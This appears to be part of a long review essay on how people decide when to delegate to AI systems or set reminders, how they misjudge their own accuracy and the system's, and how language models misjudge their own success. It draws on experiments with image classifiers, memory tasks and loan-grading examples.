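The participants also delegated too few images, even though they knew how accurate the system was. Those in the first experiment would have got three more right answers by delegating everything. At five cents each, they lost little money, but classifying the images took them almost an hour and pressing a button to delegate would have been quicker, so neither pay nor effort explains why they kept so many.

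The loss was much larger in the third experiment, which Fügener and colleagues ran with 289 people in February 2021. Half the participants delegated no more than one image in a hundred. The group that worked under the original conditions averaged only 53% accuracy, so delegating every image would have gained them more than 20 right answers.

The other group in this experiment saw their own answer, the system's answer and the correct one after each of the hundred images. They delegated 12.4% of the images, compared with 12.0% without feedback, and got 54.4% right, compared with 53.4%. Neither difference was significant, and their certainty still did not follow difficulty on the hard images. However, accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than in the earlier experiments, which Fügener and colleagues attribute to careless work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. People who pay little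 attention to the images probably pay little attention to the feedback too, so the result is weak evidence about whether feedback helps people who are paying attention.

Fügener and colleagues argue that algorithm aversion was not the problem, since people delegated much more after hearing a good strategy. The increase shows that they were not firmly opposed to delegating, but not that they were willing from the start, because participants tend to do what an experimenter recommends, and the inflated certainty ratings look like reluctance. General overconfidence would also have reduced delegation, since a person who believes she gets 85% right has no reason to consult a system that gets 77%.

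*Enhancing AI Use*, a later experiment on delegation to an image classifier, covered 56,000 decisions and suggests that both trust and a wish for control affect how much people delegate. People delegated about 20% of the images when they had no information about the system's certainty or results, and about 29% when they saw its certainty before each choice and learned afterwards whether it had been right. Those who called the system reliable and dependable delegated more, while those who agreed with statements such as "I trust myself more than others" delegated less. These are correlations, but they suggest that misjudging the difficulty of the image is not the only reason people delegate too little.

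### Chemists and drug candidates

Fügener and colleagues doubt that experts know their limits better than online workers classifying everyday photographs, a task that requires no training. They cite studies in which training only slightly improved metaknowledge, or knowledge of one's own limits, and one in which trained doctors had less of it than novices.

*Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (He, Hua and colleagues, 2024) studied experts searching for new drugs. In each round, an algorithm recommends molecules to test and reports how uncertain its predictions are. Pharmaceutical chemists then choose which molecules to test, overriding the recommendations if they wish, and the results improve the algorithm for the next round. Within a fixed budget, the chemists and the algorithm together found promising molecules at least twice as efficiently as either did alone. As with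 the images, having the algorithm delegate to the humans worked better than the reverse.

The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies differ in that the chemists saw the algorithm's recommendations and made the final decisions, so they were taking advice as well as receiving delegated work. The finding that teams did better with more expert chemists shows the value of knowing chemistry, but not that experts are better at telling which molecules they will misjudge.

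### Whether language models can do the delegating

Even if people are poor at choosing which cases to hand over and a 2016 classifier was good at it, letting the system choose may not work as well with a language model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why. The researchers collected answers to questions on science, facts, long texts and the detection of deception from more than 420 lay people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The model answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers adjusted these confidence ratings to match the model's actual accuracy on a separate set of questions, then tested several rules for sending low-confidence questions to people.

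On the 952 test questions, the model alone got 68.9% right and a majority vote of the people got 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between their answers based on the model's confidence got 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the model alone. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule could have gained about 85. The best rule therefore achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain, compared with about three-quarters for the system in the image experiment.

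Part of the reason is that the model's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The other part is that the questions on which the model was least confident were also hard for people. The model got 37.7% of them right and people got only 28.4%, so sending them all to people would have made the result worse. Xu and colleagues tested only lay people, however, and specialists might have answered many of the science questions correctly.

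They also found that people and the model tended to fail on different kinds of question. In one set of deception cases, for instance, people caught attempts at social manipulation while the model caught technical threats. Sorting questions by kind might therefore work where relying on confidence did not. The loan officer who hands over applications from the self-employed is using such a rule, which requires no insight into individual cases.

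Several studies have tested whether language models can predict their own mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models by having them estimate, before starting, their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks. All of them overestimated their success, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The models then decided whether to accept each of a series of contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, with tasks chosen so that each model could solve half of them. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. The models thus resembled the participants who delegated consistently according to how certain they felt.

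After a few failures, some models, notably Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, began to turn down more contracts and earned more. They had hardly become better at telling good contracts from bad ones so, in the terms used for Ruth and Tom, experience had reduced the harm from their bias but barely changed their sensitivity.

Overconfidence persists in newer models. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on two sets of computer tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. A bank that knew the size of this overestimate could raise its threshold to compensate.

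Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, gave language models almost the same choice that the image classifiers' users had. Each model saw how well a teammate had answered a set of questions, then chose whether to answer or delegate each new one. Most models delegated more to better teammates. But after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's length and topic, whether a model kept a question correlated only weakly with whether it could answer it, at 0.3 at most. Several models also misjudged difficulty, delegating questions with numerical answers more often than other questions even though they did better than average on them.

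Only one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 2024, did better with a teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone. The gain was 5 percentage points on one set of questions and 9 on another. Some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Like the people in the image experiments, they kept too many cases, and the wrong ones.

Telling a model to be more careful mainly changes how much it delegates. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) tested nine open models that could answer a question themselves or call a search tool. Just before each model decided, the researchers inserted one sentence into its reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer" or its negation. The sentence of doubt raised tool use by about 21 percentage points over the sentence of confidence. Only 42% of the decisions changed by the inserted sentences changed for the better, meaning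 that the model called the tool on a question it would otherwise fail or answered one it could solve itself. Choosing at random which decisions to change would have given about 40%.

Stronger models are now in use, and Barkan and colleagues saw some improvement across successive Claude models. The image classifier also had an easier task, because it chose among fixed categories and scored each one, whereas a language model has to estimate its confidence in an open-ended answer or in completing a long task it has not begun. Evidence that one system's confidence is reliable is therefore no reason to trust the other's.

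A bank that wanted its system to choose which files go to the loan officer could test the idea on old loans. It would need to check whether the system makes more mistakes on files it gives low scores, and whether the officer grades those files better than the system does. The image classifier appears to have passed both tests. GPT-5-mini did poorly on the first, and the people who worked with it did poorly on the second.

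## Overrating and underrating one's own ability

People in the image experiments delegated too few images, as overconfident people would. Psychologists have measured bias in self-judgement most precisely with a memory task, in which people mostly offload too much.

### Ten points for memory, fewer for reminders

Gilbert and colleagues review the experiments that use this task. A box on the screen holds six numbered circles, and participants drag them to the bottom edge in order. Whenever a circle leaves, a new one appears with the next number. A few of the new circles are blue, orange or pink for two seconds before they turn yellow like the others. The colour means that the circle must go to the edge of the same colour when its turn comes. If circle 7 must go left, participants can either memorise this while they move 2 to 6, or drag the 7 next to the left edge as soon as it appears and leave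 it there as a reminder.

Before each round, participants choose whether to rely on memory or use reminders. Each coloured circle that ends up at the correct edge earns ten points if they rely on memory and fewer if they use reminders, with the exact number for reminders changing from round to round. On some rounds the computer assigns the method, so the researchers can measure how accurate each person is with and without reminders.

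Suppose a participant gets 65% of the coloured circles right from memory and 97% with reminders. Memory earns her 10 × 0.65 = 6.5 points per circle on average, and reminders earn her 0.97 times the offer. She should be indifferent between them when

*offer = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders*,

which is 10 × 0.65 ÷ 0.97, or 6.7 points.

| Offer for reminders | Average points with reminders | Average points from memory | Better choice |
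|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 6.5 | Memory |
| 6 | 5.8 | 6.5 | Memory |
| 7 | 6.8 | 6.5 | Reminders |
| 8 | 7.8 | 6.5 | Reminders |

The researchers then fit an S-shaped curve to her choices to find her actual switching point, the offer at which she is equally likely to pick either method. If that offer is 5 points, her reminder bias is 6.7 − 5 = 1.7. A positive figure means she uses reminders when memory would earn her more, and a negative figure means the reverse. Because the calculation uses each person's own accuracy, someone with a poor memory can set many reminders without being biased.

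These numbers are close to the averages for 82 people in an experiment by Ngai and Gilbert. Their best switching point was 6.66 and their actual one was 5.06, a bias of 1.60. Gilbert and colleagues report that studies with this task have consistently found a bias towards reminders, and that differences between people in the size of the bias are stable over time.

A person with a bias of average size loses few points. Ngai and Gilbert's participants played 16 rounds with five coloured circles each, and every offer from 2 to 9 points came up twice. Someone with the average figures would choose wrongly only when the offer was 6, and would lose about 7 of the roughly 560 points she could have earned. But people varied widely. The gap between the best and the actual switching point, regardless of direction, averaged 2.3 points in this group. Losses grow quickly as the gap widens, because a person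 makes more wrong choices and loses more points on each additional one.

### Underconfidence and effort

The bias arises partly because people underrate their memory. Before the main rounds, the same 82 people predicted that they would get 47% of the circles right from memory, but they got 65%. Someone who expects to get 47% from memory and 97% with reminders should switch at about 4.9 points, which is close to the 5.06 points at which these people switched. So on average their choices were consistent with their mistaken beliefs.

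But underconfidence cannot be the only reason people set too many reminders. In an experiment that Gilbert and colleagues describe, one group came to overrate their memory after practising on easy rounds and receiving encouraging feedback. If confidence alone explained the bias, they would have set too few reminders. Their bias towards reminders shrank, but they still set too many. As the experiment with pay suggested, people also set reminders partly to avoid the effort of remembering. Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, add that some may not want to look stupid by making mistakes.

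### Whether low confidence makes people offload

Experiments with word pairs also link confidence to offloading. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) had people study lists of 40 pairs, of which they could save up to 20 on the computer. In the test, people saw the first word of a pair and had to supply the second. A right answer won 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. On half the pairs they could spend 3 points on help, which gave them the first two letters of the answer if they had saved the pair. Turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth 40 points, so help raises the expected score if it makes a right answer more likely by over 7.5 percentage points. People sensibly saved more of the unrelated pairs, which are hard to learn, than of the related ones (75% against 15%).

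In three further experiments, with 27, 40 and 40 participants, people also rated their confidence before answering. Those with less confidence asked for help more often. This remained true when Hu and colleagues controlled for how well each person remembered the words without help (partial correlations of −0.66, −0.51 and −0.43).

Such statistical control is imperfect, because a memory test measures ability only roughly, and confidence may reflect some real ability that the test missed. But Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, cite an experiment in which people's confidence in a perceptual task predicted how many reminders they set, even though that confidence was unrelated to how well they remembered. Ngai and Gilbert cite Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024), who found that both general confidence and confidence in the particular task play a part in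 offloading.

Boldt and Gilbert tested whether the link between low confidence and setting reminders depends on an experimenter explaining the strategy. They told 188 people that moving circles near an edge could help them remember, and left 175 others to think of it themselves. Everyone first practised "charging" the circles by dragging them over a picture of a battery, so that moving them wouldn't feel like cheating. The instructed group then set reminders for about 53% of the special circles, and the uninstructed group for about 39%. In both groups, less confident people set more reminders regardless of their actual accuracy. Accuracy predicted reminders only weakly in the uninstructed group and not at all in the instructed one. The uninstructed group is the closer parallel to people with access to a language model, who mostly decide for themselves when to use it.

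It matters when researchers ask about confidence. Once people knew that they could use reminders, the more confident ones set more of them, presumably because they expected to do well with that help. A bank that asks its officers how sure they are of a grade should therefore tell them whether to take the system's help into account.

These findings are correlations, and a cautious person might both rate herself low and set many reminders without one causing the other. The best evidence that confidence is a cause comes from the experiment with easy practice and encouraging feedback. The feedback was always true and varied only in wording, from "excellent work" to "room for improvement", yet this was enough to change people's confidence and use of reminders, though not their memory.

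Grinschgl and colleagues gave students invented test scores. The scores did not affect how much the students offloaded, although low scores worsened their opinion of their memory in general. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that general confidence drives offloading, and it makes it more plausible that a common cause, such as caution, explains the evidence linking the two.

Habit also affects how often people offload. Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, had 158 students listen to strings of two to ten letters and then report them. In one part of the experiment, students could write the letters down as they heard them. Those who had practised with long strings did so more often in the main task than those who had practised with short ones, particularly when the strings were short and they hardly needed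 to. Students' confidence did not predict how often they wrote letters down, but their motivation to report them correctly did. Gilbert and colleagues describe a similar effect in the task with the circles, where people who first had to use either reminders or memory tended to keep using the same method once they could choose.

Habit might explain why people set more reminders after hard practice, but not why the wording of feedback can also lead them to set more. Low confidence therefore probably makes people offload more in a task they have just practised, though it is one influence among several. Habit may also lead an officer who learns to use the system on the most difficult files to keep using it on easy ones, even if she is sure of her own judgement.

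### People who think they need no help

In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave 249 people logical reasoning questions and advice from an AI system. Participants who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the system too little, so they did worse than they could have with its help. The researchers were studying the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overestimate how well they do it. These people may be the least inclined to take good advice, although they have the most to gain from it. One explanation for the effect is that they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes.

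The link may look stronger than it is. Overestimation is the score people think they got minus their actual score, so a low score increases it whatever they believe. Ngai and Gilbert found a similar problem with their plan to correlate underconfidence with reminder bias. Both measures contain the person's accuracy from memory, so they could be related even if beliefs did not influence choices. Ngai and Gilbert instead predicted each person's actual switching point from the best switching point and the person's confidence. Lower confidence still went with more reminders in five of their six groups.

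In the example of the hundred applicants, the loan officer lost twice as many right grades by overrating herself as by underrating herself. But overrating changed her choice only when it exceeded 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for underrating.

Whether people overrate or underrate themselves depends partly on the task. With the circles, young and middle-aged adults mostly underrate themselves, and Gilbert and colleagues report that people are often too pessimistic about remembering to do things later. With letters, people overrate themselves. Chiappe and colleagues describe an experiment in which people knew they would remember less of a longer string but still overestimated how much they would remember, especially of the longest strings. The error also depends on age, though studies differ on how. In one study that Gilbert and colleagues review, younger adults judged their memory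 for the circles accurately and adults over 65 overrated theirs. In another, the younger adults underrated themselves and the older ones were about right.

A common explanation is that people overrate themselves on hard tasks and underrate themselves on easy ones because their estimates vary less than their results. The results with letters fit this pattern, as do those of the older adults, who remembered less than the younger ones, but the results with circles do not. Boldt and Gilbert's participants got 85% right and expected between 75% and 80%. In Engeler and Gilbert's much harder version, untrained people got 50% right and expected only 34%, so they underrated themselves more on the harder task.

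Another possibility is that people judge themselves by how often they notice a failure. Someone who has forgotten where a circle goes usually knows it, and in Engeler and Gilbert's version a circle turned red if it went to the wrong coloured edge. Someone who gets a logic question wrong has no such sign, because the reasoning seemed sound. This is a guess, since the studies differ in many other ways. If it is right, the loan officer is more likely to overrate than underrate herself, because she can't tell that a grade is wrong until the borrower stops paying.

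Individual errors can also be large in both directions even when the average error is small. In Ngai and Gilbert's second experiment, untrained people underrated their memory by only 5.5 percentage points on average, but a typical person was off by 25 points. If a bank told all its staff to trust themselves less, it would help those who overrate themselves but mislead those who underrate themselves.

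### Predicting one's score and then seeing it

A useful remedy therefore has to raise some people's estimates and lower others'. Engeler and Gilbert tried to do this by having people compare their predictions with their results. Their 116 participants played nine practice rounds, five from memory and four with reminders. Before each round, half of them predicted what share of the coloured circles they would get right. After the round, they saw their prediction and result and were told whether they had underestimated or overestimated themselves. The other half played the same rounds without predictions or feedback.

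| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy from memory | 50% | 56% |
| Predicted accuracy from memory | 34% | 59% |
| Best switching point | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Switching point that fits the predictions | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Actual switching point | 4.1 | 4.2 |

The switching points are estimates from the groups' average figures, including how well people expected to do with reminders. Training corrected people's beliefs but hardly changed their choices. The trained group's reminder bias was 1.64, compared with 1.16 in the untrained group. The small change in choices suggests that beliefs did not govern them, even though untrained people chose almost exactly as their beliefs implied.

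Engeler and Gilbert had paid everyone a fixed $7.50, so participants could avoid the effort of remembering without losing money. Ngai and Gilbert suspected this had hidden the benefit of training. They repeated the experiment with a £1 bonus for people who scored in the top half, and shortened the training to five rounds done from memory.

In their first experiment, 82 people received the training and 82 played the same practice rounds without it. Trained people then underrated their memory by 11 percentage points on average, and untrained people by 18. The average size of the error in their predictions, whether too high or too low, was 16 points for trained people and 26 for untrained people. The trained group's reminder bias was about half as large (0.81 compared with 1.60). This time people's choices followed their beliefs, as trained people's predictions implied a switching point of about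 6.1 and they switched at 6.3.

The second experiment, with 416 people, tested which part of the training helps. One group had no training, a second only made predictions, a third also saw its results, and a fourth received the full training, with the statement about underestimating or overestimating in bold.

| Training | Confidence bias | Confidence error, ignoring direction | Reminder bias | Reminder error, ignoring direction |
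|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.5 | 25.4 | 0.79 | 2.42 |
| Predictions | −13.1 | 28.2 | 0.71 | 2.29 |
| Predictions and results | −9.5 | 17.5 | 0.38 | 1.86 |
| Full training | −11.6 | 19.4 | 1.13 | 1.99 |

Ngai and Gilbert preregistered a test of whether training reduced the two biases, and found that it did not. People with the full training were on average more underconfident and more biased towards reminders than people with none, though these differences could be due to chance. The benefit appears only when the direction of the biases is ignored. They had not preregistered that analysis, although they had also reported it for the first experiment.

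A good argument for ignoring direction is that training that raises one person's estimate by 20 points and lowers another's by 20 may leave both better off without changing the average. The improvement in reminder use was also similar in the two experiments, at 0.39 and 0.43 points, but neither difference between full training and none would be significant in a conventional two-sided test. The evidence that training improves people's predictions is stronger. By the end of the first experiment, trained people's predictions were off by 11 percentage points. With only 20 circles per person, luck alone moves such a score by about 8 or 9 points, so the measured error could hardly have been lower than that.

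Across the three experiments, full training changed the average reminder bias by −0.79, +0.34 and +0.48 points. Such training therefore does not reliably correct a group's general preference for reminders. At best it brings individuals somewhat closer to the choices that suit them, and perhaps only when they have a reason to care about the result.

People's estimates of their own ability improved because they saw their results. Making predictions without seeing results did not improve the estimates before the main rounds, and telling people outright that they had overestimated or underestimated themselves did not improve them further. Repetition probably matters too. Ngai and Gilbert contrast their five rounds with an experiment in which people saw only one comparison of their predicted and actual scores, which improved self-estimates for only one of the four abilities tested.

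People should also write their predictions down. At the end of the second experiment, Ngai and Gilbert asked participants what they had originally predicted. In every group, the remembered predictions had shifted towards participants' actual results, by 5 to 9 percentage points on average. An officer who relies on memory may therefore believe she judged herself well all along.

A more direct remedy is to tell people which method will earn them more. In an earlier experiment that Engeler and Gilbert describe, such advice eliminated the average reminder bias. However, the adviser must already know how accurate each person is with and without help.

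Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three ways of correcting people's confidence in their own judgement when they make decisions with AI advice: having them consider why the opposite answer might be right, having them think of their confidence as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Correcting self-confidence improved the joint results of people and the AI system, and people relied on the system more rationally in some respects, though not in all.

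### When the aid can be wrong

Some findings about reminders probably apply to AI systems too. The link between low confidence and offloading also appears outside the laboratory. Ngai and Gilbert cite a study in which people set more reminders for their own everyday plans when they doubted that they would remember them. Grinschgl and colleagues cite research finding that people offload less when they think an aid is unreliable. The bias is less likely to be in the same direction, since people use too many reminders but the users of the image classifier delegated too little.

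The training also worked under favourable conditions, as participants saw their results within seconds and immediately used what they had learned in the same task. It is not known whether the effects last or whether the training helps with other tasks. A loan officer could recreate some of these conditions with old files whose outcomes the bank knows. She would predict how many of twenty applicants she will grade correctly, grade them, see her score and repeat the exercise, with separate sets for salaried and self-employed applicants.

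A larger difference is that reminders in these experiments hardly ever failed, so people had to judge their own memory but hardly needed to judge the aid's accuracy. Suppose reminders worked only 75% of the time for the participant who gets 65% right from memory. She should then switch to reminders only when they offer at least 10 × 0.65 ÷ 0.75 = 8.7 points. If she believes they work 97% of the time, she will switch at 6.7 points, and learning more about her own memory will not correct the mistake.

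Better self-knowledge can lead to worse choices. Suppose the officer grades 70% of a certain kind of applicant correctly and the system grades 75% correctly, but she underrates both by 10 percentage points. She thinks she gets 60% right and the system 65%, so she correctly hands these applicants to the system. If training then corrects her estimate of herself but not of the system, she will think she gets 70% right and the system 65%. She will keep these applicants and grade five more in every hundred wrongly.

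He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave some participants a tutorial showing that the AI system's advice could be wrong. The tutorial improved self-assessment and reliance among people who had overestimated themselves, but it may have made reliance worse among people who had underestimated themselves.

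## Estimating how good the system is

Training that corrects the loan officer's estimate of herself can leave her worse off if she still misjudges the system. When the bank installs a new system, she has no results to judge it by, so she relies on her general ideas about computers, the supplier's description and, before long, the first few answers she sees. All of these can make the system look better than it is, although some people expect too little of it.

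### Expectations of computers

For most of the history of computing, people have held computers in high regard, according to *Credibility and Computing Technology*, a magazine article for computer scientists. Its evidence comes from popular culture, such as films and novels in which the computer is an infallible sidekick.

In experiments, people showed a similar attitude toward expert systems, an early kind of advice program. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), Dijkstra and colleagues report that 84 people thought expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers, even when both gave the same arguments. People also thought a problem was easier when the advice on it supposedly came from an expert system and was laid out as rules. They had no evidence that the system was good, so they must have relied on what they already believed about computers.

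Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, studied what people do when an expert system is wrong. Of 71 participants, 36 agreed with the incorrect advice every time. They reported less mental effort than the others, found the cases easier and remembered less about them. Dijkstra concluded that they had trusted the system and hardly studied its advice.

The participants' own behaviour determined which group they were in, so the comparison doesn't show that trust came first. Someone who was tired or bored might have agreed with everything to get finished, whatever she thought of the system. But if Dijkstra is right, people who start with a high estimate of the system tend to keep it, because they don't study the advice and so don't find the mistakes that would lower it.

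### The same advice from people and from an algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured how much people rely on the same advice when only its stated source changes. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (the actual weight was 164), and guessed again. Some were told that the advice was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others were told that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm only took the average.

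The measure of reliance is the weight on advice:

*weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)*.

People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 45%, which means that someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would change their guess to 152. Two further experiments, in which people predicted the chart positions of songs and how much a stranger would like a possible date, had similar results.

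| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Predicting song rankings | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 specialist researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give the algorithm 14 percentage points less weight than human advisers.

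In a fourth experiment, most participants chose to rely on an algorithm they knew only from a description. The task was to estimate where a US state ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants read that the algorithm was a "sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts". Before seeing any information about the state or any estimate, they chose whose answer would determine their bonus. Given a choice between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, and 66% chose it over themselves.

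Participants' confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 on the rating scale), but they were more confident in their own estimates (2.86) than in another participant's (2.53). So they were less willing to use the algorithm in place of their own judgement mainly because they rated themselves more highly than they rated strangers, not because they thought less of the algorithm.

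A preference for algorithms doesn't prove that people overrate them. In another experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, people should have given the single person's advice a weight of about 50% and the algorithm's about 100%, but they gave them 24% and 34%. Although they gave the algorithm's advice more weight, they underused it by more than they underused the person's.

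All these people judged the algorithm before seeing it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues cite experiments by Dzindolet, Dietvorst and others in which people turned to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. One explanation is that people initially expect automated aids to make hardly any mistakes. Weight on advice can't confirm this, because it measures how far people moved their estimates towards the advice, not how many errors they expected.

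### The calibration gap in language models

Users of a language model usually have more to judge by than a label, because the model can explain its answer in fluent prose. Steyvers and colleagues found that people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading these explanations. They also measured how much people overestimated the accuracy of the answers.

The researchers compared the model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen answer out of the four options. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true". Without seeing the model's probabilities, 122 people read the question, the answer and the explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

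Steyvers and colleagues then calculated the calibration error of both against the correct answers. They call the difference between the two errors the calibration gap.

| Model | Error of the model's confidence | Error of people's confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (multiple choice) | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 16.0 points |
| PaLM2 (multiple choice) | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 13.7 points |
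| GPT-4o-mini (trivia) | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 2.4 points |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's error was mostly overconfidence. The small gap between GPT-4o-mini's calibration error and people's is misleading, because calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The model was somewhat underconfident, while people still tended to overestimate it. A related measure that counts only overconfidence was 0.8 points for the model and 8.4 for people.

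Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues wanted questions at every level of model confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o-mini got 85% of a large sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who knew from ordinary use that it was right 85% of the time would have seemed to overestimate its accuracy by 22 points. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM2, which got 50% right in the experiment and 51% on the full set of questions.

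People who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging the system's answers. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each topic and compared those who expected to get more than half the questions right with the rest. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 28.9 points in the first group and 29.2 in the second. But expertise was self-rated and most participants had no specialist training, so real specialists might judge the answers better.

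### Longer explanations

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the confidence stated in the model's answers (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, both close to chance. In the terms used for Ruth and Tom, longer explanations increased people's bias without improving their sensitivity. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality, much as Dijkstra's participants seem to have relied on the source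 of the advice.

If two systems grade loan applicants equally well, but one gives only a grade and the other adds a page of reasons, a loan officer is likely to think the second is more accurate. The reasons are useful if they let her check the grade against the applicant's file, but their length doesn't show how accurate the grade is.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model's explanations sound surer than its internal probabilities warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences among answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so training may favour convincing explanations. Alternatively, once a model has produced an answer, it may then produce whatever text best fits that answer, including a firm defence of a guess. The experiments tested neither idea, but they showed that people took notice of phrases such as "I am not sure", which suggests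 that stating a system's confidence could correct some of the error.

### Judging other tasks from one answer

Someone who has seen a system answer a few questions has to guess how it will do on others. Such guesses are usually right about a human adviser, since a person who can solve hard equations can almost certainly add. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied whether they are also right about language models.

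They argue that a better model can give worse results in use. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second does better on any ordinary test, because it correctly answers every question the first does, and others too. A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic. If she sees the second solve a problem in multivariable calculus, she may conclude that it can do all of mathematics and give it single-variable problems, which it can't solve.

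The invented numbers below show how many correct answers she could lose this way. She has 100 questions of each kind, and on her own she would get 90, 80 and 50 right, or 220 in all.

| What she hands over | Arithmetic | Single-variable | Multivariable | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, to the weaker model | 100 | 80 | 50 | 230 |
| Everything, to the stronger model | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
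| Arithmetic, to the stronger model | 100 | 80 | 50 | 230 |
| Arithmetic and multivariable, to the stronger model | 100 | 80 | 100 | 280 |

With the stronger model she can get 280 right, but if she overestimates it she gets 200, fewer than with the weaker model or with no model at all. The third row shows the opposite error. If she first sees the stronger model fail at single-variable calculus, she may decide that it can't do the harder kind either, and she then gets 50 fewer right than she could have.

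Vafa and colleagues score a model by its average accuracy on the questions people give it. By this measure, the weaker model gets 100% in the first row, and the stronger one gets 67% in the second. The measure leaves out what the user would have done with the other questions. If she couldn't do any calculus herself, she would get 200 right answers by handing everything to the stronger model, but only 100 from the weaker one. She would then be better off overestimating the stronger model, unless a wrong answer did more harm than no answer.

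Vafa and colleagues also prove that whenever one model is better than another in this strict sense, and neither is always right or always wrong, some way of choosing questions makes the worse model score higher. But the proof doesn't show that people choose questions in that way, so the researchers also collected data on people's inferences.

In one survey, people first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The survey did not name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles, and the researchers collected 18,972 pairs of estimates.

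Seeing one answer usually didn't change how well people expected the system to do on another, randomly chosen question. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey, and it predicted whether an answer would change people's estimates with an AUC of 0.81. According to its predictions, people change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

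Some of the inferences were sensible but wrong. People who saw Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, answer an economics question correctly trusted its arithmetic more, but it got a basic sum wrong. It named what the philosopher Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two characters had done something clearly wrong. It kept track of three football players who swapped positions, but failed on an almost identical question.

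To compare models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions in place of people's estimates. A model scores well if people expect success on questions it gets right and failure on questions it gets wrong. Correctly expecting failure counts for more when the user is more cautious. For a user who would hand over a question only if she was at least 99% sure the model would get it right, it counts 99 times as much as correctly expecting success.

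| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B (small) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scores highest of the eight models tested when users need to be only 50% sure, and lowest when they need to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

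The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the difference in the last column is just over one point, from a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The scores also rest on simulated beliefs after a single answer, and nobody in the study handed a question to a model. The scores are clearer evidence that people learn little from their inferences. Each score in the last column is roughly the average probability people give to the model failing on questions it will get wrong. It is below 40% for all three models, weak or strong, so people would give the model a better than 60% chance of answering these questions correctly.

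### Whether beliefs about the system change offloading

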